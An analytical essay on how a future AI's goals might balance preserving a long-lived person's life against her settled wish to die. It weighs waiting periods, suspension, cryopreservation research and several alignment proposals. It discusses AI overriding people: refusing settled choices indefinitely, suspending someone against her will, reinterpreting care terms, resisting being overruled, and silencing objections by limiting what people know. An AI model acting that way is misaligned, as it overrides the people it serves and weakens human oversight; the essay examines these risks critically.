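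*Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer models on 60 short medical dilemmas. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 endorsed the proposed action in 39 to 44 percent of their answers. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, did so in 17 percent. On average, pairs of models agreed 79 percent of the time, and 76 percent when the case involved a patient's autonomy. The typical scenario was 18 words long, which leaves out most of what an AI would know about Mara.

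Models can agree with one another and still disagree with doctors. *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* covers 44 cases about patient autonomy, seven of them about refusing treatment. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.73 with one another but only between 0 and 0.32 with the consensus of a panel of doctors. Their agreement with the panel rose to between 0.73 and 0.82 after the researchers worked to improve it. A model's first answer is therefore weak evidence of what a later version would do, because its designers may be able to change it. The designers would also have to decide whose judgment the model should match, and a panel of rabbis or libertarians might give quite different answers from a panel of doctors.

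Two models can also give the same answer for different reasons. Mitsuyama and colleagues compared the models' explanations in seven cases where every model had answered "no", and found important differences in two. One AI might decline to help Mara because it has a duty to protect her life, and another because it has no duty to help anyone die. She would see the difference only if she tried to act alone, because only the first would stop her.

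## Could reversible suspension take the place of death?

Regardless of who has authority over Mara's life, the AI can reverse a refusal to let her die but not her death. Economists have worked out when this difference is a strong reason to wait and when that reason no longer applies.

### What is waiting worth?

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop a piece of wilderness when nobody is sure how much it is worth and development can't be undone. Someone who compares only today's estimates will develop too readily, because waiting might show that the wilderness is worth more than they thought. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open "quasi-option value". The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying a decision when the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible and there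 is a chance to learn more.

Mara's request clearly meets the first two. As for the third, the AI might discover an illness it had missed, or her wish might pass. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) note in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. In Mara's case, it arrives only if the AI waits, since nobody can find out whether a dead person would have changed her mind. This strengthens the case for delay at first. But once the AI has nothing more to learn about her, the option value is zero, even though death is irreversible.

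### When should the AI stop waiting?

In the earlier example, 1,000 people ask to die. Fifty of them have a lasting wish, and half of the other wishes lapse each year. Suppose a mistaken death is as bad as 100 years of unwanted life. If the AI makes everyone still asking wait another year, each has one more unwanted year, but some change their minds and avoid a mistaken death.

| Years already waited | Passing wishes left | Wishes that lapse in the next year | Loss avoided by waiting (years) | Unwanted life caused by waiting (years) |
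|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 950 | 475 | 47,500 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 30 | 15 | 1,484 | 80 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 93 | 52 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 46 | 51 |

Waiting another year is worthwhile only until year ten. The benefit keeps halving after that while the downside hardly changes, so the AI has no reason to keep waiting for a better result.

The date depends little on how bad a mistaken death is. If it is as bad as 10,000 years of unwanted life, the date moves only to year seventeen, because each doubling of the loss adds one year. If the loss is the 1,400 years that Mara could expect to live, the date is year fourteen, and she would wait four more years.

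How quickly the passing wishes lapse matters much more. If only 10 percent of them lapse each year, and a mistaken death again loses 100 years, waiting is worthwhile until year 49.

#### An AI that never stops waiting

The waiting ends only because the AI learns from Mara's persistence. Suppose it instead assumes that she has a 2 percent chance of changing her mind in the next year, no matter how long she has been asking. Waiting then avoids an expected loss of 2 years (2 percent of 100) and causes a loss of 1 year. The calculation is the same in year 10 and year 1,000, so the AI never releases her. Any fixed chance above 1 percent has this effect. If a mistaken death counts as 10,000 years, any fixed chance above 0.01 percent is enough.

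Designers could cause this by accident, perhaps by telling the AI never to be too sure what a person will want in future. That instruction does no harm if the AI's estimate of the chance that the person will change their mind can keep falling, but how fast it falls also matters. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet, gives 1/(n + 2) after n years without a change of mind. The estimate is 1 in 12 after ten years and takes 98 years to fall to 1 percent. An AI that used this rule would release Mara after about a century if it counted a mistaken death as a loss of 100 years. If it counted the loss as 10,000 years, she would have to wait nearly 10,000 years and would almost certainly die in an accident first.

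### Pausing a life

Waiting is hard on Mara because she has to live through it. Suspension would spare her that by putting her in a state without experience, from which the AI could later wake her. Some AI designs penalize irreversible effects, and suspension would incur little of that penalty.

If, in the example, waking fails one time in ten and people otherwise lose nothing, someone suspended by mistake would lose 10 years on average instead of 100. The AI could then suspend people in year seven instead of letting them die in year ten.

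But suspension pauses Mara's wish to die along with everything else about her. If the AI wakes her after 50 years, it may have found new ways to help her, but it won't have learned whether her wish would have passed. Suppose it wakes her for one day every 50 years to ask if she still wants to die. Over 1,400 years, she would be awake for 28 days, which she would experience as four weeks in a row of being asked the same question. Suspension therefore can't replace the first years of waiting, when most passing wishes lapse.

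Novelists have used the idea for decades. In Cory Doctorow's *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom* (2003), technology has abolished death, and people who tire of the present can "deadhead", or sleep through as many years as they like. The narrator's friend Dan decides to deadhead until the heat death of the universe. People in Banks's Culture novels can make a similar choice, called Storage. Larry Niven's *A World Out of Time* (1976) is less comforting. Its hero has himself frozen because he has cancer, and comes back to a future state that expects him to work for it.

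### Dying in order to live

Some philosophers have proposed something like suspension for people who are dying today. *Euthanasia and Cryothanasia* (Minerva and Sandberg, 2017) defines "cryothanasia" as painlessly pausing the life of someone with unbearable and incurable suffering, by preserving them at very low temperature in the hope that later medicine can revive and cure them. The law now allows preservation to begin only after a doctor has declared the person dead. In 1990 Thomas Donaldson, who had a brain tumor, sued for the right to be preserved before it damaged his brain further. A California court found that he had no constitutional right to an assisted death.

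Minerva and Sandberg argue that the usual objections to euthanasia don't apply to cryothanasia:

1. People ask for euthanasia to end their suffering, and death is a side effect that most of them would gladly avoid.
2. Preservation also ends the suffering, and it might avoid the side effect.
3. The doctor intends to extend the patient's life. Pausing the body's processes isn't bad in itself, or medically induced comas would be bad too.

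They recognize that the low chance of success may be the strongest objection. If preservation doesn't work, allowing it is like letting people jump off a cliff because they believe it will make them immortal. They reply that nobody can estimate the chance well, and that a dying person has little to lose. They consider the choice rational if the number of good years a person gives up, divided by the number they might gain, is less than the chance of success. If that chance is 1 percent, someone should give up no more than 0.1 years for a possible 10, or 0.8 years for a possible 80 (the paper misprints this as 8).

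Andrade and Redondo's *Is Cryocide an Ethically Feasible Alternative to Euthanasia?* (2024) also defends cryocide for terminally ill patients who consent, arguing that it avoids critics' main objection to euthanasia, which is that euthanasia actively seeks the patient's death. BioEdge's *A cool idea for an afterlife* is more skeptical, and calls it jarring to find the Christian idea of dying in order to live in an article by utilitarians. According to Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026), ethicists warn that combining assisted dying with a paid preservation service could test the intent of Oregon's law and raise problems of consent. A patient might die months earlier because a company had sold them hope. Minerva and Sandberg accept that this could happen, but think it can be a reasonable gamble for someone who is already very ill.

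None of this fits Mara well. The limit rules her out at any chance of success below 100 percent, because she would give up about 1,400 healthy years to gain roughly the same number later. The limit also treats every healthy year as a benefit, which she disputes. Donaldson wanted to be preserved because he hoped to live, whereas if Mara agreed to suspension, only the AI would be hoping for her to live.

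### What have scientists revived?

Scientists have brought kidneys and pieces of brain back from very low temperatures, but never a whole mammal. Most of this work uses vitrification, which replaces much of the water in tissue with chemicals that stop ice from forming, then cools the tissue until it becomes a kind of glass.

The largest success is with kidneys. Phelan (2026) reports in *Scientists Just Revived Pig Kidneys Frozen for a Year* that a team at the University of Minnesota stored pig kidneys at −150 °C for months, and one for over a year. After the team warmed the kidneys and transplanted them into pigs, the kidneys regained their color and produced urine. The team has not yet shown that these kidneys can keep an animal alive long term, according to *Media Monitor* (2026).

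Brains are harder to preserve, and they matter most here because a person who woke without their memories or character would arguably be somebody else. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026) vitrified thin slices of mouse hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, and kept them for up to a week. After warming, the nerve cells signaled to one another again, and their connections could still grow stronger with use, which researchers think underlies learning. The team could study the slices only briefly, because such tissue deteriorates within 10 to 15 hours even without vitrification.

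German and colleagues also vitrified whole mouse brains inside the skull for up to eight days. About a third of the attempts produced working slices. The researchers tested only slices cut from these brains, so they revived no mice and could not check whether memories had survived. In BBC Science Focus' *We’re closer than ever to bringing back life from cryogenic freezing*, German describes the study as "not a demonstration of whole-organism cryostasis".

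Evidence from human tissue is more limited. *Cryopreservation of human cortical organoids using vitrification* reports that lab-grown clusters of human brain cells behaved much as usual after vitrification. These clusters are far smaller and simpler than a brain. *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, a post about a 2026 preprint, describes samples from a dead man's brain, which researchers stored in liquid nitrogen for four years. The tissue had shrunk severely, though the connections between cells were still recognizable under a microscope.

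#### Preserving structure without reviving it

Nectome, an American company, fixes the brain with chemicals that lock its molecules in place, then cools it. A fixed brain can't start working again when warmed. The company is betting that the brain's structure holds everything that makes a person who they are, and that later technology will be able to read that structure and restore the person.

*Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, a March 2026 post by Nectome's founder, shows images of a pig brain, preserved after death, in which the connections between nerve cells appear traceable. The best human brain the founder has preserved was not traceable. Work on it began about 90 minutes after death, and the company now thinks it has only about 12 minutes. The founder wrote in the discussion of an earlier post, *Less Dead*, that Nectome had not yet preserved any clients.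 One commenter there objected that the pig study used just five animals and that the procedure failed in the first two.

*Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (McKenzie, 2026) surveyed 334 American physicians. Their median estimate was a 25.5 percent chance that preservation under ideal conditions would keep enough information in the brain for future revival. Forty-four percent would support starting the procedure before the heart stops in patients who combine it with assisted dying, and 29 percent were opposed. Few physicians have any experience of preservation, so their estimate is better evidence of how open they are to the idea than of how likely it is to work.

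A superintelligence might do much better. Yudkowsky and a co-author argue in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that an AI able to offer immortality could "almost surely" restore someone from a well-preserved brain. Mara's AI would have a further advantage because it could suspend her while she was healthy. If it could do this reliably, the open question would be whether she should accept.

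### Would suspension satisfy anyone?

An AI that wants above all to prevent deaths should favor suspension, perhaps too much, because someone suspended in a safe place can't have an accident. If it counted suspended people as alive and cared about nothing else, it would have a reason to suspend everybody, including Mara's contented neighbor. An AI that adds up wellbeing would make the opposite mistake of seeing each suspended year as wasted, and would want to wake Mara as soon as it expected her life to be good on balance. Neither AI could safely offer suspension unless it also needed Mara's consent, both to begin and to end it.

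Whether Mara would consent depends on why she wants to die. If she is weary and wants no more experience, suspension gives her that at once. She might even prefer it to death if she wants to skip a bad century but is curious about the next one. Her family would also suffer a gentler loss, though some of them might find it harder to mourn a person who could come back.

If Mara thinks her life is complete and should have an ending, suspension would not give her what she wants, because it leaves open the possibility that her life will continue. She may want her granddaughter to inherit her house, her friends to hold a funeral, and her 300 years to be a finished whole. Such things matter a great deal to people who are dying now, so it would be a mistake to dismiss her wishes as merely symbolic.

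She might also be afraid of being woken. The people or machines in charge by then could want something from her, as in Niven's novel, or could alter her mind while she was still suspended and unable to argue. Minerva and Sandberg describe cryothanasia as "a radical surrender of control to future generations" and suggest this may be one reason few people sign up for preservation. They are answering the charge that preservation is an unhealthy attempt to control life, but that surrender counts heavily against suspension for someone whose main reason for dying is to keep control of how her life ends.

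If Mara refuses, suspending her anyway would be hard paternalism, at the top of the ladder of intervention. It would hurt her less than centuries of forced life, but she could no longer protest or persuade anyone, and an AI could easily mistake her silence for evidence that the problem was solved.

### Is endless suspension different from death?

Suppose Mara accepts suspension on the condition that nobody ever wakes her. She would have no further experience, as if she were dead, yet by most definitions she would be alive. Minerva and Sandberg point out that the standard definitions of death all require something irreversible, such as the permanent loss of brain function or circulation. Some supporters of preservation go further and say that a person is dead only when the information in their brain cannot be recovered. *Cryonics, euthanasia, and the doctrine of double effect* concludes that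 if this "information-theoretic" criterion is right, Donaldson was not asking for euthanasia.

Doctors already face a version of this problem. Under the dead donor rule, surgeons may remove vital organs only from people who have died. In *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'*, Stein (2026) reports that a procedure that keeps blood flowing through a donor's organs still troubles bioethicists despite new guidelines. If doctors can restart the circulation, they have to explain in what sense its loss was irreversible. One answer is that nobody will restore the patient to life. By that standard, Mara would be dead once everyone was bound to leave her suspended, and alive again if somebody broke the promise.

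For the AI, suspension is better than death only because Mara might be woken. If there is no chance of that, suspension has no option value. If the chance is large, Mara hasn't been given the permanent end she asked for. No wording of the agreement can avoid this conflict, because the possibility of waking reassures the AI but worries Mara.

The longer suspension lasted, the less it would also differ from death. If an accident had a 0.1 percent chance each year of destroying the place where Mara was kept, she would have about a one in four chance of surviving 1,400 years. Dan, who means to sleep until the end of the universe, has in practice chosen to die at some unknown date.

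### Who decides when to wake her?

Mara would probably want to set the conditions herself, before suspension begins. She could choose among several, and each has its own weakness.

| When the AI wakes her | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| On a date she chose | She may wake into a world she would have wanted to avoid. |
| When a certain event happens, such as a new treatment or a request from her granddaughter | Somebody has to judge whether it has really happened. |
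| When the AI thinks she would be glad to be awake | The AI may want her awake, and it can influence whether she is glad. |
| Never | If the decision was a mistake, nobody may correct it. |

Someone has to honor these terms for centuries while Mara can't defend them. Nectome plans to set aside enough money to store each client for 100 years, and its founder hopes that if preservation becomes popular, voters will protect the people they love. Both depend on living people continuing to care. An AI might be a more faithful guardian than a company, but it would also have the strongest motive to reinterpret the terms. In Banks's *Excession* (1996), a ship that looks after people in Storage poses their bodies in scenes from old battles. This does them no harm, but they have little say in how they are treated.

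Mara's conditions will also become outdated. Suppose she asked to sleep for 500 years, and after 100 the AI learns that the facility will fail. She left no instructions for this. Waking her briefly to ask would respect her judgment but break the agreement. Letting her die without asking would risk a death she didn't want. A good agreement would specify who may wake her in an emergency, for how long, and what the AI must do if she hears the news and asks to die for good.

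## How could an AI's goals balance protecting life with respecting choice?

An agreement about suspension protects Mara only if the AI's goals give it a reason to keep the agreement. Researchers have suggested several ways to write such goals, though few were considering requests to die. The goals would also have to work for people in a very different position, such as Daniel, who is 30. His partner left him this morning, and an hour ago he thought about dying for the first time.

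The table gives the most likely result of each approach for both of them. The entries are inferences from more general proposals.

| What the AI's goals require | Mara, after ten years of asking | Daniel, in a sudden crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Respect every competent refusal | It stops her treatment if she refuses it. | It protects him if it thinks he can't decide competently. |
| Interfere only to serve a person's own plans | It may not force her to live. | It may hold him back briefly. |
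| Support wellbeing with the person's consent | It depends on what guidance she has agreed to. | It protects him if he agreed to this earlier. |
| Promote wellbeing, with autonomy as a fixed limit | It may not force her to live. | It depends on whether the limit allows short delays. |
| Follow public rules | It depends on the rules. Today's would refuse to help her. | It refuses to help him and offers support. |
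| Let moral theories bargain | It probably lets her die after an agreed wait. | It keeps him safe for now. |

### Respecting a competent refusal

In *A testable framework for AI alignment*, Habdank (2026) proposes training AIs to believe that our universe is a simulation, and that its creator runs it to learn from human lives and sees everything the AI does. He calls this Simulation Theology. In one passage, he describes the AI as a "steward" of human choice, an idea we can judge without accepting the theology.

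An AI steward may offer help and information, but it doesn't override a competent person's informed refusal, even of lifesaving help. If it can't know what the person would choose, because they are unconscious, in shock or too young to decide, it helps, since death rules out every later choice. It also never uses its power to impose one person's choice on another.

This would let Mara end her yearly injections, and the AI would have to stop giving them even if her granddaughter begged it to continue. But the passage is about refusing help, so it doesn't settle what the AI should do if a healthy person asks for help to die. Mara would need that kind of help if her treatment had permanently changed her cells.

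Daniel is awake and can tell the AI to leave him alone. The AI must comply if it considers him competent, but should protect him if it considers him to be in shock. The result depends entirely on a test of competence that the passage doesn't supply. The test would have to be fast, since nearly half of the Austrian patients described earlier went from first thought to attempt within ten minutes. The AI would therefore need permission to protect Daniel first and assess him afterward, with a firm limit on how long the assessment could take.

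The rule that an AI should respect people's choices might be safer without the theology. Simulation Theology bases this rule partly on the claim that coerced lives would be useless to the creator, who might then end the simulation. Habdank acknowledges that this threat has less effect on an AI that is less convinced of the theory. Designers who want an AI to respect Mara's refusal could train it to do that directly.

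### Testing interference against a person's own plans

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, offer a more exact test. They separate a person's considered values from the preferences that happen to drive a particular choice. Interfering with a competent adult for their own good is justified only if all of these are true:

1. The helper knows what the person would choose if they were well informed and had thought it through.
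2. The person doesn't know some fact that would change their choice.
3. There is no way to tell them in time.
4. The burden of interfering doesn't outweigh what the person would otherwise risk losing.

In their example, two friends are talking on a subway platform. One wants to go uptown but absentmindedly steps onto a downtown train, and the other pulls them off. Pulling the friend off passes the test. Injuring the friend or stopping the whole train would fail the last condition.

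The AI might pass the test with Daniel. It may know from years of contact how much he values his friends and his future, and a night of unwanted company is a small burden compared with losing his life. The second condition is less certain, because he may have heard that most crises pass but be unable to believe that his own will. Designers would have to decide whether a distorted view of one's prospects counts as not knowing a fact.

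Forcing Mara to live would fail. If she was missing some fact, the AI has had ten years to tell her.

London and Heidari also set two conditions for any acceptable treatment of a person, and these are harder to apply to Mara. The AI must leave her at least one way to live above a basic minimum, which covers life, health and control over her surroundings. It must not take away the kinds of life she values most. Killing Mara at her request would violate the first condition. Keeping her alive by force would violate the second if every life she valued had an ending she chose.

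London and Heidari's model suggests a way to both protect life and respect choice, because it is based on the options a person has before choosing. Suppose the AI gave Mara a switch that ended her treatment. She could still choose to live, so she would keep every option she had before and gain one. By this reasoning, the AI may give her the switch but may not end the treatment itself. London and Heidari didn't design the model for this purpose, and it doesn't cover how a person's options change over a lifetime.

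London and Heidari are more comfortable with limits that people set for themselves. Someone who sends regrettable messages when drunk can install software that makes them solve a math problem first. The person chooses this in advance, and it restricts only one kind of behavior for a short time. Mara at 20 could have told the AI to keep her safe for a month if she ever suddenly asked to die. This would have protected her in a first crisis and expired long before her tenth year of asking. If Daniel had made the same arrangement, the AI could protect him without guessing at his considered values, which London and Heidari expect helpers to misjudge often.

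### Supporting wellbeing without taking charge

*Positive Alignment* proposes that AI should help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. To avoid paternalism, it distinguishes guidance that people have agreed to from goals that others impose on them. One person might authorize an AI to hold them to their long-term aims, while another might prefer an AI that just follows instructions.

This would work for Mara only if she could change her mind about the guidance, but it won't protect Daniel if he can cancel his during a crisis. The paper describes many independent sources of oversight as better than a single one, so Mara might be able to switch to a system with different rules. Daniel could then look for the most permissive system, unless all of them required the same minimum delay. If one AI ran everything, neither of them could switch.

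*Positive Alignment* also warns that a system becomes oppressive if it treats the human good as settled. An AI would make this mistake by assuming that a longer life is always part of flourishing. It would also make this mistake by taking Mara's weariness as proof that her life was over, since a good life can include struggle and even suffering.

Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that if an AI is certain of its goal and sees no value in being corrected, people's power to overrule it hinders that goal, even when the goal is human welfare. The AI would have a reason to keep people alive and well but not necessarily to leave them in charge. Clark calls this paternalism "coherent." He makes exceptions for goals that treat autonomy as a fixed limit or value people's self-rule for its own sake.

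If the AI treated Mara's refusal as a fixed limit, it would never weigh that refusal against the value of her extra years. But a limit with no exceptions would also stop the AI from holding Daniel back for ten minutes. Designers would have to restrict the limit to settled choices or allow short delays, and they would again need a way to tell when a choice is settled.

### Following public rules

OpenAI wants its models to follow a chain of command, in which the company's rules outrank users' instructions, instead of pursuing humanity's benefit on their own. The company says that if it trained them to obey only instructions it thought were good for society, it would be judging morality on a very broad scale.

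Whether such an AI helped Mara would depend on the rules that take priority over her request. Today's rule against self-harm would block both her request and Daniel's. Under OpenAI's guidance on side effects, models should also favor reversible actions, which would count against helping either of them die.

OpenAI thinks that even very capable models will need written rules. A capable model can often do mathematics without detailed instructions, because an answer is right or wrong, but intelligence doesn't settle how to trade one value against another. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people would have no specific policy to dispute, and the model would make all the decisions. With a written rule, Mara could at least see why the AI had refused her and argue for an exception.

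The chain of command doesn't determine what the highest rule should be, though. If that rule were to preserve every life, a perfectly obedient AI would keep Mara alive forever.

### Letting moral theories bargain

Designers might not know which moral view is right. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, suggest imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely one thinks it is to be true. Its members represent theories, unlike those in the parliament of Maras described earlier, who represent versions of one person.

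The delegates bargain as though a lottery will decide the result, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. The lottery they expect gives a majority a reason to compromise, because even a small minority seems to have some chance of getting its way.

Suppose the AI is 60 percent confident that Mara's settled choice should decide and 40 percent confident that it should protect her life regardless. Delegates for each view score their favorite result at 100 and the other side's favorite at 0. A compromise, in which she waits two more years and then may die, scores 85 with the delegates for choice and 55 with the delegates for life. In a 60–40 lottery between the two extremes, the delegates for choice would expect 60 points and the delegates for life 40, so both groups do better by voting for the compromise.

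The same parliament would treat Daniel differently. The delegates for choice could argue that he hasn't made a settled choice yet, so all 100 could vote to keep him safe tonight.

The parliament also stops an extreme theory from controlling the decision. Suppose the AI gave a 1 percent probability to a theory on which Mara's death is a million times as bad as wrongly keeping her alive. If the AI multiplied each theory's probability by its stakes, that theory would count for 10,000 (1 percent of a million) and all the others together for less than 1, so the AI would always refuse her. In the parliament, the theory gets only one delegate in 100.

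The compromise might not last, because when the two years are over, the parliament could meet again and the delegates for life could bargain for another two. Newberry and Ord recognize that separate decisions can add up to a series that is worse, according to every theory, than another available one. Deciding everything at once avoids this, but it would be extremely complicated. They leave open when a parliament may repeal its earlier decisions. For Mara, the delegates would need to agree on her release date and on what new evidence could postpone it.

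### Would a kind AI still be a master?

All these proposals concern how an AI should use its power over Mara. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, objects to the AI having that power at all. He starts from a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that if we are lucky, computers might keep us as pets. A pet with a kind owner may roam the house freely, but only because the owner allows it.

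Sparrow relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom. For Pettit, one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at its own discretion, without having to respect the other's interests as they see them. Whether it actually interferes makes no difference. Sparrow uses this account to answer three defenses of a friendly AI:

- **It would interfere only for our good.** So would a benevolent dictator, and people who can act only while a dictator allows it are not free.
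- **It would only carry out our wishes.** Power is compatible with freedom only if people can challenge it and stop it. A superintelligence could probably defeat any attempt to stop it.
- **It would never want to harm us.** It still could if it did want to. Making its motives impossible to change would be risky, because its fixed idea of our interests might turn out to be wrong.

Letting Mara die doesn't answer this objection, because she would still need the AI's permission, which it could refuse. Her contented neighbor, who has never asked for anything, is just as much in its power. Permission to die also doesn't make the rest of a person's life free, just as it wouldn't free a prisoner.

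London and Heidari define domination as using power to make someone serve the powerful party's goals, whatever that person values. By that definition, an AI that helped Mara live and die by her own plans wouldn't dominate her. But this doesn't address Sparrow's concern about what the AI could do later.

A better reply is to give Mara a right that doesn't depend on the AI's agreement. Her treatment could lapse unless she renewed it, and a human clinic with its own equipment could care for her as she aged. A court could hear her complaint and order the AI not to interfere. Pettit accepts that a government can have power over free citizens if they can effectively contest its decisions, and these arrangements would give Mara a similar check on the AI. Daniel could complain to the same court if the AI held him longer than the rules allowed.

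Sparrow would doubt that any court could control a superintelligence. If he is right, no rule about dying can make Mara free, and his argument is a reason not to build the AI, as he concludes. But limits on power can be partly effective. Mara depends less on the AI's goodwill if it would have to defy a court openly to keep her alive than if it could simply refuse her request.

### Protecting people from dangerous options

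Yudkowsky worried about the opposite danger, a benevolent AI that gives people whatever they ask for. His 2008 essay "Devil's Offers" discusses John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*, in which machines give adults almost unlimited power over their own minds and never stop them from harming themselves. MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] Devil's Offers* summarizes the essay's main point as the danger of living where a single failure of resolve can leave someone permanently addicted or with a damaged mind.

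Yudkowsky suggests that the more dangerous an act is, the less help people should get in doing it. He compares this to gravity, which nobody calls a tyrant for keeping them from floating into space and dying. People who study hard can still build a spaceship. He finds it harder to justify taking away a dangerous power that people have gained for themselves than withholding one in the first place.

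This is a good argument for not offering death to Daniel. If he could die just by asking, one terrible hour in a life of 1,400 years would be enough to end it. An obstacle that takes a month to overcome would protect him without anybody having to judge his character.

It is a weaker argument for refusing Mara. People can find a way around gravity, but Mara might have no way around an AI that had removed every danger from her surroundings. Skill is also a poor test of whether someone should die. A brilliant person in a crisis might overcome an obstacle that would stop a less able person with a settled wish to die. Requiring someone to ask repeatedly over several years is fairer, since almost anyone can do it and a passing crisis usually doesn't last that long.

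Yudkowsky once told people that a superintelligence would surely respect their decisions, but he later came to think he had said so because the idea was easy to sell. In the essay, he accepts that a benevolent superintelligence might not offer certain choices, and he doubts that people would be wise to second-guess it. That doubt is reasonable if the AI understands people well. But if it has left out something they care about, as in the simulations of disobedient robots, people would need to second-guess it to discover the error.

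### Who should set the rule, and who could change it?

Nobody has tested any of these rules over centuries, so the first version will probably contain mistakes. If the AI enforced that version permanently, those mistakes would last as long as the AI did.

Suppose a rule is too strict and wrongly refuses to let ten more people die each year. Together, they would have lived through 550 unwanted years after a decade and 50,500 after a century, ignoring the few who died in accidents. The harm would be about 92 times as great after ten times as long, because everyone the rule had refused would still be waiting. If a rule were too lax and wrongly let ten people die each year, 100 people would be dead after a decade and 1,000 after a century.

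Repealing the strict rule would free everyone still waiting, though it couldn't give them back the years they spent waiting, while repealing the lax rule couldn't bring back anyone who had died under it. This is a reason to start on the strict side, but only if people can really change the rule later.

If the AI's makers wrote the first version alone, one company's values could bind everybody for centuries. A majority vote would include more people but could force one group's moral views on another, as could coherent extrapolated volition. Each person could instead make part of the decision. Public institutions might set minimum protections, such as a check for illness and a one-year wait, and people could choose more for themselves. A devout believer could tell the AI never to help them die, while Mara could keep to the minimum.

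People would also need a way to change their settings that doesn't let them undo those settings in a crisis. One solution is to make a shorter wait take effect only after the old one has passed. If Daniel had chosen three years, he could reduce it to one, but the change would start in three years. A longer wait could begin at once, unless he had already made a request, because he might then be under pressure to withdraw it.

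The shared minimum would need regular review. OpenAI publishes its rules so that people can criticize them, and it compares them to a constitution that courts clarify as unexpected cases arise. Any change has to be explicit, which makes it harder for a rule to shift unnoticed, but the company still approves it. For an AI with power over everyone's life, people outside the company would have to approve changes, and the AI would need to accept their decision even when it disagreed.

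The AI's power to override people could also expire every 20 years unless they voted to renew it. If they didn't, the AI could still offer treatment and try to persuade people to live, but it could no longer force anyone. People who disliked the rule could then end it by not renewing it, without having to defeat the AI. But a deadlocked government could accidentally remove Daniel's protection, so the AI might need to keep the power to impose a short delay after the deadline.

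Reviewers could hear from people the AI wrongly refused but not from those it wrongly let die, so they would have to examine the records of every death. Silence from the living could also mislead them. Clark distinguishes people who trust an AI because they can see that it behaves well from people who stop objecting because it has limited what they know. Reviewers would therefore need to interview people the AI had refused, including those who had stopped asking, without the AI present.
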